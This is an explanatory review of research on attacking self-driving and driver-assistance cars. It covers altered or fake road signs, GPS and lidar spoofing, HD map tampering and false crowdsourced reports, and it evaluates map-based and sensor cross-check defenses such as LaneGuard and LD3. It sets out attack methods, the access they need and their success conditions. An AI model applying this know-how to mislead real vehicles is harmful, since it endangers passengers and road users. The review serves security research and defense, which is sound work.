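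The researchers then printed a lottery advertisement, changed one of the winning numbers to 30, and attached it to the back of a car. The unit in the car behind displayed a 30 km/h limit, and also a 50 km/h limit from a number in the original advertisement. The same paper mentions a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign, so advertisements can be misread as road signs even without an attacker.

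False lane markings have had less testing on production cars, and accounts of the best-known case differ. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that in 2019 stickers on the road made a Tesla veer into the wrong lane. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) attributes work of this kind to Tencent's Keen Security Lab but says that nobody had yet demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. If Sato and colleagues are right that Tesla's system uses maps only for navigation, the car had no stored lane to compare with the stickers.

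### Altered speed limits

Morgulis and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman mainly field-tested altering attacks. They generated about 1,500 altered speed limit signs and showed them on a television screen to a camera connected to a research classifier. About 100 fooled the classifier from more than 90% of viewing angles. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

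An ordinary car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, which is much more realistic than 5 mph, while the team recorded its sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so a pattern chosen at random would do worse.

Morgulis and colleagues also scored attacks differently from Wang and colleagues. They counted an attack as a failure when the car displayed nothing, which would be a success in a hiding test. But they counted an attack as a success when the altered sign made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain.

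*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, showed that a misread sign could change a car's speed. The tests used two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, both with an older Mobileye camera. A short strip of black tape made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The cruise control started to accelerate toward 85, and the testers braked well before the car reached that speed.

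The car sped up only when the driver first switched on the cruise control in a particular way. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Mobileye replied that the altered sign would fool a person too, according to MIT Technology Review. McAfee says many people who saw the sign did not realize anyone had changed it, but that doesn't show whether they would have read it as 35 or 85.

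Nobody has tested whether a car's later reading of an altered sign replaces the earlier one in memory. A sticker may work from far away but not close up, so that the car first reads 85 and then 35. The driver would see the correct limit if the second reading replaced the first, but the false limit if the first stayed in memory. For stop signs, Wang and colleagues suggest that a car might display both readings at once or alternate between them.

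### Was there a stored limit to compare?

Most of these studies don't report whether the car had a stored sign or limit for the place, or whether its software used one.

| Test | Effect on the car | Stored sign or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues, altered limits | Wrong limit or frozen sign reader for about 40% of the signs | Not reported |
| McAfee, altered limit | Car began to accelerate from 35 toward 85 mph | The manual describes a comparison, but the stored limit at the test site is unknown |
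| Nassi and colleagues, billboard | Car stopped | Not reported |
| Nassi and colleagues, advertisement | False limit on the display | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, hidden signs | Sign missing in 2 of 30 combinations | None possible for the temporary signs |
| Ma and colleagues, false signs | False sign on the display in 97% of passes | Not reported |

The McAfee test is the most interesting of these because the type of car it used apparently had stored speed limits to compare with the signs. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page from a Model S owner's manual, the car determines the speed limit by analyzing the signs its camera detects and comparing them with "GPS data". A satellite position contains no speed limit, so "GPS data" must mean limits stored for each location. Where there are no signs, the car uses the stored limit alone.

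The comparison did not stop the car from accepting 85 mph, either because the test site had no stored limit, which would be likely on private land, or because the car had one and followed the sign anyway. McAfee doesn't report which, and the manual doesn't cover what the car does when the sign and the stored limit disagree. If the stored limit was 35, a rule of obeying the lower figure would have made the car reject the 85, but it would not have helped with Ma and colleagues' false 5 km/h sign.

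Tesla's manuals also show a drawback of relying on stored speed limits alone. The older *How Speed Assist Works* notes that the cameras could not yet detect speed limit signs, so those cars had only the stored limits. Tesla's newer *Speed Assist* lists incorrect or outdated limits in the map database among the reasons the function may fail, along with signs hidden from the camera.

In response to McAfee, a Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that autonomous cars would use other data, such as crowdsourced maps, as well as sensing. Fortune (2020) reported that manufacturers were adding maps that contain the proper speed limit. Neither gave test results. None of these studies compared what the same car displays when it passes the same altered sign on two closed roads, one with a stored speed limit and one without, though this experiment would be informative and fairly simple.

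## Simulated attacks on the car's position and its map

The altered signs and posters in the tests on production cars all acted through the camera. Software that relies on a map gives an attacker two more targets: the car's estimate of its own position and the map itself. Researchers have studied both mostly in simulators and on recorded sensor data. Some of their success rates are close to 100%, but they measured these under conditions they chose, not on cars in traffic.

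### A green light from the next junction

A position error moves the region where Apollo searches for a traffic light. In 2021 Tang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this to make a car run a red light without touching the light or the camera. They ran Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator, on a two-lane road with several junctions. The light at the first junction was red, and the light at the next, also in the camera's view, was green. Without interference, Apollo always stopped at the red light.

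The team then shifted the car's satellite position 3 m sideways when the car was about 25 m from the light. With the example lens used earlier, this error moves the search region by 240 pixels, more than eight times the width of the signal housing. The region now contained the more distant green light instead of the red one. The software read green, and the car drove through the red light in all five runs.

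The attack's success depended on the size and timing of the shift. With a shift of 2 m or less, the red light stayed in the region and the car stopped. Shifts between 3 and 4.5 m worked in at least four of five runs. Larger shifts moved both lights out of the region, and the car stopped because the software found no light. If the shift came too late, the software had already committed the car to stopping. A shift that came too early could make the car leave the road before the junction, because the steering kept correcting an error that did not exist.

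In a second scenario the first light was green. A 5 m shift left no light in the region, and the car stopped at the green light in every run because the map contained a light that the detector couldn't find. Stopping when a mapped light can't be found also makes the red-light attack harder. If the shifted region only misses the red light, the car still stops, so the attacker also needs the region to contain a green light. A planner that drove on when it found no light would resist the forced stop, but it would run the red light whenever the region missed it.

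The 100% success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from five runs at the best of several settings. An attack with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. Tang and colleagues also used only one simulated road and altered the position in software, without a transmitter.

The most important limitation is that the simulated car used only satellite positioning. Apollo offers this mode for vehicles without lidar, but by default it combines satellite and lidar measurements. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler attack would work on a satellite-only car. If the false position were on a road without traffic lights, the map would show no light to check for, and the car would run the red. The rule of stopping when a mapped light is not detected therefore protects a car only if it has looked up the right junction.

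### Combining satellite positioning with lidar

Most driverless designs estimate position from several sources: satellite signals, motion sensors, and lidar scans matched to the HD map. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which stores a position estimate x and its variance P, the square of its uncertainty. When a measurement z with variance R arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

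K = P/(P + R)

new estimate = x + K·(z − x)

The filter usually discards or limits measurements that are too far from the estimate. A common test rejects z if (z − x)²/(P + R) is above 3.84, which should exclude only 5% of genuine measurements. The table shows how far one false satellite reading could move the estimate in a one-dimensional example with invented uncertainties. The satellite reading has an uncertainty of 10 cm in both cases.

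| Uncertainty of the estimate | K | Largest false offset accepted | Resulting shift of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.2 | 22 cm | 4 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.9 | 62 cm | 56 cm |

When the filter's position estimate has little uncertainty, a false satellite position barely shifts it, and the next lidar readings correct the shift. Apollo's filter receives five lidar positions for every satellite position. If the estimate is more uncertain, the filter accepts a false satellite position with a larger error and gives it more weight.

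Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested Apollo's filter on a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. For each ten-second stretch, they searched for the false satellite positions that would most shift the filter's estimate of the car's position. They found that combining sensors protects a car most of the time. In 76% of the stretches, even the worst false positions could not shift the estimate by 0.9 m, roughly enough to take a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 8 cm.

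In 14% of the stretches, however, the shift exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. Once the estimate had drifted far enough, the filter rejected the lidar positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect, because the false satellite signal then controls the result. It mostly occurred when ordinary sensor noise made the filter's estimate or the lidar position unusually uncertain. An accurate map doesn't prevent it, because the filter discards the lidar positions, which come from comparing the road with the map.

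An attacker outside the car can't observe the filter's uncertainty. The team's attack, FusionRipper, therefore assumes that the attacker follows the target in another vehicle, transmits false signals and watches for the slight drift that indicates a vulnerable moment. The researchers simulated it on six recorded drives, starting at every possible moment. With two minutes available and the best settings for each drive, at least 97% of attempts moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91% moved it the 2.4 m or more that would put the car in the oncoming lane. Successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. On the Sunnyvale drive, random false positions moved the estimate that far in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

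Those rates are for an attacker who already has the best settings, which differed for every drive. When the team chose settings through trials beforehand, average success fell to 84% and 81%. Only the Sunnyvale recording came with an HD map, so for the other five drives the researchers substituted an ideal lidar system that always reported the true position. They argue that this makes the attack harder, which is plausible because lidar errors help cause the take-over effect. But the evidence on real map matching therefore comes from a single drive of 257 seconds.

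According to Synced (2021), the team told 29 companies about the problem before publishing. Seventeen had started to investigate, and one was working on a fix. The researchers advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars for the time being.

### Newer attacks on localization

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the car's own motion influenced the take-over effect, whereas Shen's team had concluded that it hardly did. In their simulations, the filter gave satellite positions more weight as the car accelerated, and the same false signal caused a larger error at higher speed. Zhang's team designed attacks for moments of acceleration and high speed and compared them with FusionRipper on an Apollo recording, adding generous errors to the simulated signals. Their method succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, compared with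 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper.

FusionRipper's lower scores show how much such rates depend on the test. They may also reflect the choice of settings, since the developers of a rival method made the comparison. Zhang and colleagues went further than the earlier work by testing their attack on a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. The vehicle hit obstacles at the side of the road while moving at 1 to 4 m per second, or at most 14 km/h.

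The lidar measurements that normally correct a false satellite position can also be false. In lidar spoofing, an attacker aims laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points that aren't there. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first practical lidar spoofing attack on map-based localization in a moving car. They also developed a score for how vulnerable the map matching is at a given place. Vulnerability presumably varies because a street with many distinctive shapes gives the software more to match than a bare road does.

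Nobody seems to have published a test that combines FusionRipper with the traffic-light attack. Tang and colleagues left this for future work. Shen, who co-wrote both papers, covers the two attacks in separate chapters of a dissertation, *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2022). Zhang and colleagues measured whether the car left its lane, but not how it read a signal.

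A joint attack would probably be less useful than it sounds. The red-light attack needs a position error of about 3 m just before a junction. If the car uses only satellite positioning, the error appears at once, and the car can reach the junction before drifting far. If the software also uses lidar, the error has to build up, and the car steers the opposite way as the error grows. By the time the error reached 3 m, the car would be about 3 m out of place, already enough to put it in the oncoming lane, so the misread traffic light would be a secondary danger.

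### Changing the map itself

An attacker who can edit the map doesn't need to interfere with any sensor. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, describe three ways this might happen. The attacker could compromise a company or server in the map's supply chain, feed false observations into the process that updates the map, or edit an open map such as OpenStreetMap that a driving system uses. (The lead author, Miyu Sato, is not the Sato whose team proposed comparing camera lanes with an online map.)

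The researchers tested the effect of a false map, but not ways of getting one into a car. They edited a map of Nishi-Shinjuku in Tokyo and loaded it into Autoware in a simulator. The edit widened one 57 m stretch of lane through a junction from about 3 m to up to 5 m. The table shows how far the planned and driven paths moved from the normal ones, measured by Fréchet distance, which here is roughly the largest gap between two paths.

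| Lane width in the edited map | Shift of the planned path | Shift of the driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped before its destination |

Each extra half meter of width moved the planned path by about a quarter of a meter. A planner that aims for the middle of the lane would do this if the lane grew on one side. The simulated car was 1.9 m wide and had about 0.55 m to spare on each side, so a sideways shift of 0.60 m would put its wheels over the real line. The widest lane produced a path that the car couldn't follow, and the car stopped.

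The team then extended the lane into the opposing one and added a center line to the map. The car followed the false line closely. An attacker could therefore choose the car's path fairly precisely, whereas widening a lane only pushes the car to one side.

Sato and colleagues tested one junction in one simulator and averaged the driven paths over only three runs. They expect other map-dependent systems to have the same weakness, but note that a real car's cameras and lidar might compensate for some errors. That wouldn't help a planner that takes its lanes only from the map, and even a car that also detects lane markings would rely more on the map in snow or where the paint has worn away.

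The paper also lists false speed limits and added, deleted or altered signs as possible attacks, but the team didn't simulate them. Their effect would depend on the rule for handling disagreements between the map and the camera. Under the cautious rule described earlier, deleting a stop sign from the map wouldn't help an attacker as long as the camera detected the real sign, but adding one to the map would cause needless stops.

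### False reports to shared maps

Public demonstrations of false reports concern navigation services, not driving maps. On February 1, 2020, Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets of Berlin. According to *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020), Google Maps changed the road from green to red, although there were no cars around. The phones were real and moving slowly, so the only error was the inference that they meant a traffic jam.

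Raponi and colleagues explain that an attacker can get the same result without going near the road. Software can imitate many phones on one computer and give each a false position. Users of some apps can also report accidents or closures by pressing a button. A service could look for crowds of phones that jump between places, but this takes a lot of computing and means tracking people's movements.

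False traffic data can send drivers on a detour or into a queue, but it doesn't change where a driving map places a lane or a stop sign. Lou's team and Sato's team both warn that fake signs or lane markings could enter a shared map when passing cars report them. Neither team tested this on a working update system, so it remains a conjecture for driving maps.

Waiting until several cars agree doesn't remove an error that they share. Suppose the company changes a sign in the map when at least eight of ten passing cars report the same new reading. If each car independently has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the cars will practically never change the map by accident. But if a sticker causes the same misreading in 90% of passes, the false reading will enter the map 93% of the time.

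Human checks like Waymo's may catch the error, since a person looking at the image would probably recognize a stop sign with stickers on it. A convincing replica of a speed limit sign would be harder to reject without asking the road authority. A false entry could also stay in the map after the sign that caused it is gone. Sato and colleagues cite industry figures showing that companies update the sign and lane layers every few days to weeks, and the base layer every few weeks to months.

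### Authenticating map updates

Sato and colleagues recommend that map suppliers digitally sign their maps. The supplier computes a signature from the map file and a secret key, and the car checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the file on its way to the car, the check fails and the car can keep its old map. A signed version number or date would also help, because otherwise an attacker might resend an old map with a valid signature.

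Signatures protect the file only after the supplier has signed it. They don't help if an attacker controls the supplier's systems or has stolen its key, or if false observations or open-map edits were already in the data when the supplier signed it. Authenticating each of Weckert's phones, for example, would not have shown that the road was empty.

Suppliers therefore also have to check the contents. Sato and colleagues suggest using map-editing software to look for inconsistent road connections before release. A similar check could flag a lane that suddenly widens from 3 to 5 m, but probably not a stop sign missing from an otherwise normal junction. Comparing each update with the previous version would at least show which signs had disappeared, so that someone could investigate. Little seems to be public about how driverless-car companies authenticate or check their updates, so it is hard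 to say how exposed they are.

### What each attacker needs

The attacks differ more in the access they require than in their reported success rates, which researchers measured in incompatible ways.

| Attack | Access needed | Who is affected | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or false sign | The roadside | Susceptible cars that pass | Production cars |
| Light or board that misleads live map drawing | The roadside | Susceptible cars that pass | Images from a test car on closed roads |
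| False satellite position, satellite-only car | A transmitter near the car | Mainly one car | Simulation |
| False satellite position, car that also uses lidar | A transmitter near the car, usually for tens of seconds | Mainly one car | Recorded drives and a slow test vehicle |
| Edited HD map | The map supply | Every car that uses the edited map | Simulation |
| False traffic reports | Many real or imitated phones | Users of the navigation service | A live navigation service |

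Roadside access is the easiest to get, and roadside attacks have the most realistic evidence. A stored map also helps most against these attacks, at least when they hide or alter something the map already records. Attacks on live map drawing are still improving. Across several networks, the near-infrared attack by Hu and colleagues raised the share of unsafe planned paths by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with undisturbed scenes.

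Using a transmitter requires more skill. Selling GPS spoofers is illegal in the United States, but according to Shen's dissertation, people can build capable ones from ordinary parts for about the price of a laptop. The attacker normally has to stay near the car, though Zhang and colleagues say their version of the attack works without a vehicle following the target. Each attack mainly affects one car, so it is better suited to harming a particular passenger than to disrupting a whole fleet.

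The map supply is probably the hardest target for an attacker to reach, and none of these studies shows anyone breaking into one. But a single edit could affect every car that downloads it, and would leave nothing at the roadside for a passerby to notice.

An attacker sometimes needs two kinds of access at once. If a car stops whenever its camera detects a stop sign or its map shows one, an attacker can make it run the sign only by fooling the camera and either editing the map or falsifying the car's position.

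## Trials of maps as a defense

Researchers have built and tested cross-checks between maps and sensors for lanes, and most of the evidence comes from one group at the University of California, Irvine. Cross-checks for traffic signs are mainly proposals.

### A navigation map against a false lane

A pattern on the road can make a lane-centering system detect a false bend and steer the car out of its lane. Sato and colleagues designed LaneGuard (2024) to detect this using a phone-grade satellite receiver and a free navigation map, both of which an ordinary car could have.

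The software finds the car on its planned route and turns the route's points into a smooth curve. It estimates the car's heading from its recent positions and redraws the route as seen from the car. A navigation map usually gives the middle of the road, not of each lane, so the software slides the route sideways until it passes through the car. It then measures the area between this route and the detected lane center over the next 20 m:

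δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane center(x)| dx

Here x is the distance ahead in meters, and the system raises an alarm if δ exceeds a threshold. Dividing δ by 20 gives the average gap between the two lines. With OpenStreetMap, this gap averaged 1.4 m in normal driving and 7.1 m under attack. The threshold of 89.8 m² corresponds to a gap of 4.5 m.

The team simulated attacks on 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads. In each, they placed a patch of fake dirt on the road that pulled the car to the left, and another that pulled it to the right. LaneGuard detected 89% of these 80 attacks, whether it used OpenStreetMap or Google Maps. It detected only 85% when it used the human driver's path instead of a map, which the researchers attribute to errors in the recorded positions. They chose the threshold that worked best on the same 80 attacks, so the detection rate on new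 ones could be lower.

The team then ran LaneGuard on 11,558 recordings of normal driving, and it raised a false alarm in 12% of the frames. They had left out slow driving and recordings in which the camera-based path strayed more than 1 m from the driver's, as happens in lane changes and turns. LaneGuard would therefore probably raise more false alarms in everyday use.

Sato and colleagues found two common causes of false alarms in LaneGuard. In one example, the software had matched the car to the wrong point on the map, so the mapped route began to curve while the real road stayed straight for about another 100 m. In the other, the car pointed slightly to the left of the road's direction. LaneGuard assumes that the car points along the road, so it raised an alarm although the detected lane looked correct.

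Neither error seems large enough alone. Over 20 m, a heading error of angle a adds 200 × tan(a) square meters, which reaches the threshold only at about 24 degrees. A bend that the map places too early would reach it only with a radius of roughly 15 m, far too tight for a car doing 45 km/h, the lowest speed in the test. Perhaps several errors coincided, or the software calculated a heading that was much further off than the car's real one. At 45 km/h a car moves about 60 cm between frames. If the software calculates the heading from two successive positions, an error of less than 30 cm between them would turn it by 24 degrees.

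The researchers tried the mean, median, minimum and maximum of δ over various numbers of frames. None of them improved the results, even though averaging should reduce random errors of that kind. The minimum slightly reduced false alarms but missed many more attacks. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to smoothing the route and assuming a heading along the road, which make successive values of δ nearly equal. An error that lasts for seconds, such as a match to the wrong point on the map, also stays in the average.

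The team also tried LaneGuard on a real highway, where it raised no false alarms in one minute of driving, or 1,200 frames. They drove 2 km at about 120 km/h without changing lanes. The 12% rate from the recordings would have produced about 144 false alarms, so this stretch was evidently easier. To simulate an attack, they added the average effect of the earlier attacks to the detected lane center, and LaneGuard missed it in four single frames. But an average attack is easier to detect than a weak one, and the team didn't place a real patch on the road.

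### One true alarm in 135,000

A false-alarm rate of 12% is a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose that one frame in a million is under attack and that the 89% detection rate applies to each frame. Over a million frames, or about 14 hours of driving at 20 frames per second, LaneGuard would raise 0.89 true alarms on average and 120,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 135,000 would be true.

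The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.89/0.12, or about 7.4. An alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from one in a million to only about seven in a million. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million frames.

If frames were independent, software could easily get close to that by raising an alarm only when more than half of the frames in a second exceeded the threshold. The false-alarm rate would then be about 4 in a million, and the system would still catch practically every attack. But averaging failed, which shows that the frames are far from independent, so voting among them would achieve little.

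The correlation means that a driver would hear fewer separate alarms. If each false alarm lasted five seconds, the 120,000 frames would produce 1,200 warnings in 14 hours, or one every 42 seconds. But the frames of an attack are also consecutive. If an attack lasts one second, one attacked frame in a million means one attack every 278 hours, during which the driver would hear 24,000 false warnings. About one warning in 27,000 would then be true, which is better than one in 135,000 but still too few for the warnings to be useful to a driver.

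False alarms probably also cluster by place, since a bend drawn badly on the map or poor satellite reception affects every car that passes. A carmaker could turn the check on only where test drives produced no false alarms, as was the case on the team's highway. That would make the alarms more believable, but an attacker could choose a road where the check is off.

### Lane markings as a check on position

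In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) used the camera to check the car's position on the map, rather than using the map to check the camera. Their system, LD3, detects false positions in driverless cars that steer by their position on an HD map. It mainly targets FusionRipper, the attack on satellite positioning that gradually pushes the car's estimated position sideways.

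LD3 measures the car's distance from the lane center in two ways, once from the estimated position and the map, and once from the lane lines that the camera detects. The difference at update i is rᵢ, and the software keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when the running total S passes a threshold. The constant b allows for ordinary disagreement between the two measurements. If b were 0.5 m, for example, a difference of 0.3 m would leave the total at zero. A steady difference of 0.9 m would add 0.4 m at each update and pass a threshold of 1.5 m at the fourth. In the team's recordings of normal driving, the two measurements never differed by as much as 0.6 m.

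After an alarm, the car can't safely pull over, because it no longer knows exactly where it is. LD3 therefore brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the car in its lane. From 26 m/s, the average speed on the highway recordings, this takes more than six seconds and about 85 m, and the car has to keep steering until it stops. To steer, LD3 combines the two measurements and gives less weight to the one that has recently shown the larger total deviation from the lane center. It relies less on the uncertainties that the sources report, because an attacker may be able to influence them.

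The researchers tested LD3 on 562 simulated attacks on recorded drives, more than 98% of which succeeded without it. LD3 detected all of them and raised no false alarms. On average, the car was less than half a meter off course when LD3 raised the alarm. Only four of the 562 cars crossed a lane line before stopping, and all of them stopped inside the lane. Detection alone would not have achieved this, since more than 75% of the attacks on one highway still pushed the car 1.9 m sideways when it braked hard but kept steering by the false position.

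Shen and colleagues also tested a small research vehicle in a parking lot at 2 and 4 m/s, feeding the false positions directly into its software. With LD3, the vehicle stopped within 10 cm of the lane center. Without LD3, the team had to press the emergency button to keep the vehicle from hitting the curb.

These results are much better than LaneGuard's, partly because the HD map and the fused position are far more precise. But a false alarm from LD3 stops the car in traffic, so it has to be much rarer than a false warning to a driver. If each of the 562 recordings counts as one attack-free trial, the true rate could still be about one in 190 even with zero false alarms. The team simulated the attacked drives by adding the sideways shift to the lane detector's output from normal driving, without new camera images, so the trial didn't test how well the detector works when a car straddles a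 line.

LD3 needs visible lane lines. In the original FusionRipper study's data, only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal in places without them, but snow or worn paint would make such places more common. The system may also miss a sudden shift of about one lane width, because it measures from the nearest lane center on the map. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and the false position is 3 m to the side, the car appears to be 0.5 m from the center of the next lane, which is within the normal range. FusionRipper's gradual drift produces larger differences before reaching that point, but the sudden 3 m shift in the simulated red-light attack on a satellite-only car does not.

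Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a similar detector, described in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*. They trained a neural network to predict the difference between the two measurements in normal driving. The software raises an alarm when its prediction is too far off. It then ignores the satellite signal and continues with the camera, map and motion sensors, whereas LD3 stops the car.

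| Simulated attack | Share of alarms that were true | Share of attacked readings detected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant false offset | 98% | 100% | none |
| Gradually growing offset | 98% | 90% | 0.6 s |

After an alarm, the average position error fell from 4.8 m to 0.4 m in a driving simulator and from 2.9 m to 0.3 m on nuScenes recordings. Chen's team also tried a running total like LD3's. Under the gradual attack, only 73% of its alarms were true, compared with the perfect score in Shen's tests. A likely reason is that it checked raw satellite positions, which are much noisier than the fused position that LD3 checks.

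The 98% figure also depends on what share of the test readings were attacked. If half were, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%. At that rate, if one reading in a million were attacked, only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real.

### When each source vouches for the other

LaneGuard relies on the car's position to check the camera, and LD3 relies on the camera to check the position. Installing both would not give a car two independent checks. Let y be the car's true distance from the lane center, p the error in the position-based measurement and c the error in the camera-based one. The software can calculate only the difference:

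r = (y + p) − (y + c) = p − c

A false position with p = 1 m and a false lane with c = −1 m produce the same r, so the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. If an attacker makes p and c equal, r is zero no matter how far the car has strayed. LaneGuard compares shapes instead of distances but has the same weakness. If a car is on a straight road but a false satellite signal places it at a nearby left-hand bend, the map will show the road turning left, and a false lane that turns left will match it.

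Shen and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous attacks could in theory bypass LD3 completely, but argue that coordinating the attacks would be very hard, because an attacker has to place a pattern on the road in advance and can't predict where FusionRipper will take effect. This argument has weakened since 2023, because Zhang and colleagues' newer attack deliberately uses moments when the car accelerates or drives fast, and cars accelerate in fairly predictable places, such as highway ramps. Researchers are also studying attacks on two sensors at once, such as the coordinated spoofing of cameras and lidar in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026).

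If an attacker controls both a car's position data and its camera input, the car needs a third source of information. Motion sensors are a candidate because stickers and satellite signals don't affect them. However, SAVIOR, an earlier method that compares sensor readings with a physical model of the vehicle's motion, did only slightly better than guessing when Shen's team tested it. It was designed for small robots and drones, where attackers aim for position errors of 5 to 10 m, whereas an error of 1 or 2 m is enough to take a car out of its lane.

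Lidar is more promising. The fusion filter rejects the lidar position during a FusionRipper attack, but separate software could keep it and compare it with the camera data and the fused result. An attacker would then also have to spoof the lidar, or push the car off course too slowly for anyone to notice. None of these studies tested such a three-way check. A human driver who is watching the road is also a third source.

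### Signs and shared databases

No known published experiment has tested checking detected signs against a map or shared database when someone has altered, hidden or added signs. Such a check therefore has no known measured detection or false-alarm rates to compare with LaneGuard's, and calculations with assumed error rates remain the best guide to how well it might work.

Several teams that attack sign readers have proposed maps as a defense. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which describes an attack with fluorescent ink, recommends HD maps because signs rarely change and ink doesn't affect a map. Map companies could update their records from official announcements without relying on cameras, but authorities would have to announce every change promptly. The paper adds that cars would still need sensors for unexpected conditions and late updates.

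*MobilBye* suggests building a database of signs through a navigation app such as Waze. Nassi and colleagues propose something similar for driver-assistance systems, in which drivers' cars would report the signs they pass. Both papers note that the check would need an internet connection and would be vulnerable to GPS spoofing.

Companies have also looked at the idea. *Systems and methods for avoiding misrecognition of traffic signs and signals*, a 2020 patent, describes matching a detected sign with databases of traffic rules, local customs, map information or GPS data. *Computer-Assisted or Autonomous Driving Traffic Sign Recognition Method and Apparatus* (2022) describes querying a remote service or a database in the car. A patent does not show that a method works or that any car uses it.

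*Methods and Apparatus for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Automated Driving Systems* (Liu and Qu, 2021), a Baidu patent application, uses mapped objects to test a car's sensors. If a sensor fails to identify an object on the map, the software can check whether another sensor identifies it and whether the first one misses further objects. A brief failure of several sensors suggests bad weather or an obstruction. A long failure of one sensor suggests an attack, in which case the car stops using that sensor. This might catch someone dazzling a camera for the length of a street, but a sticker on one stop sign would cause only one failure, and switching off the camera would be an odd response. The method also checks only for objects on the map, so it would not detect a sign that an attacker added.

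Shared databases must be accurate to serve as a check. *Automatic Validation and Correction of Road Map Features* (2024), from the German Aerospace Center, lists accidents, replacements and roadworks among the reasons sign records become wrong, and proposes that passing cars correct them automatically. This is sensible, but it makes the check circular again, since misread signs could enter the record used to check later readings.

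Imitated phones could also send false reports to a sign database. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, demonstrated this kind of attack on Waze. They proposed recording when phones physically meet, and tested the idea in large simulations. Imitated phones stand out in the resulting network because they can't meet many others on the road, as real phones do. This defense would keep imitated cars out of a sign database but would still accept an honest report from a real car that misread a sign.

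*MobilBye* describes a different defense, which authenticates the sign itself with a QR code containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. A vandal couldn't forge the signature with stickers or a projector, and the coordinates would expose a code copied from another street, unless the attacker also falsified the car's position. However, an attacker could easily cover the code, and a car that ignored signs without a readable code would then miss a real stop sign. It would also ignore every sign not yet replaced.

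### Checks that need no map

Software can also check a detection against other sensors, earlier images or the laws of physics. These checks work on unmapped streets and don't go out of date.

Tracking signs over time has protected cars from several attacks that hide stop signs. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that five published attacks fooled detectors about 45% of the time on average, but none made the tested driving system run a stop sign at the usual speeds. The software had always begun tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. Under one of the attacks, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images taken from 15 to 20 m away. But tracking, like the sign memory in production cars, gives little protection against false signs.

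A newer system, *AD²* (2026), looks for inconsistencies across space and time in the camera input of cars that use one network for the whole driving task. Such networks don't produce the intermediate object lists that many older checks need.

Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, detect false satellite positions by comparing maneuvers instead of coordinates. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, uses camera and motion-sensor data to classify the car as turning, stopping or going straight. The software then compares this with the movement that the satellite positions imply. On recordings from Tuscaloosa, Alabama, with simulated attacks, the system detected every false turn and every false movement of a stationary car. When the reported position froze while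 the car kept moving, it was right in 88% to 93% of cases. But the method isn't designed to detect slow drift, so it would not replace LD3 as a defense against FusionRipper.

Checking whether a detected object is physically plausible can expose phantoms. *MirrorGuard* (2026) addresses an attack in which a mirrored board reflects a parked car, causing the lidar to register a phantom vehicle on the road. Among other things, the defense checks how brightly the phantom reflects the laser. In simulations with Autoware, an undefended car stopped for the phantom. With the defense, the car didn't stop in any of ten drives, because the software removed 98.63% of the phantom's lidar points.

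Better sign classifiers are another option. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a vision-language model to train smaller networks. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four networks trained with the vision-language model read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 for ordinary versions. The test was small, and all the photographs were taken from less than 5 m away, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in 0.4 seconds.

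### Attackers who know the defense

A defense that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to evade it. Sato and colleagues point out that researchers keep defeating newly proposed defenses against adversarial examples. Tests against attackers who know how the defense works therefore matter more than headline detection rates, but few of these systems have been tested that way.

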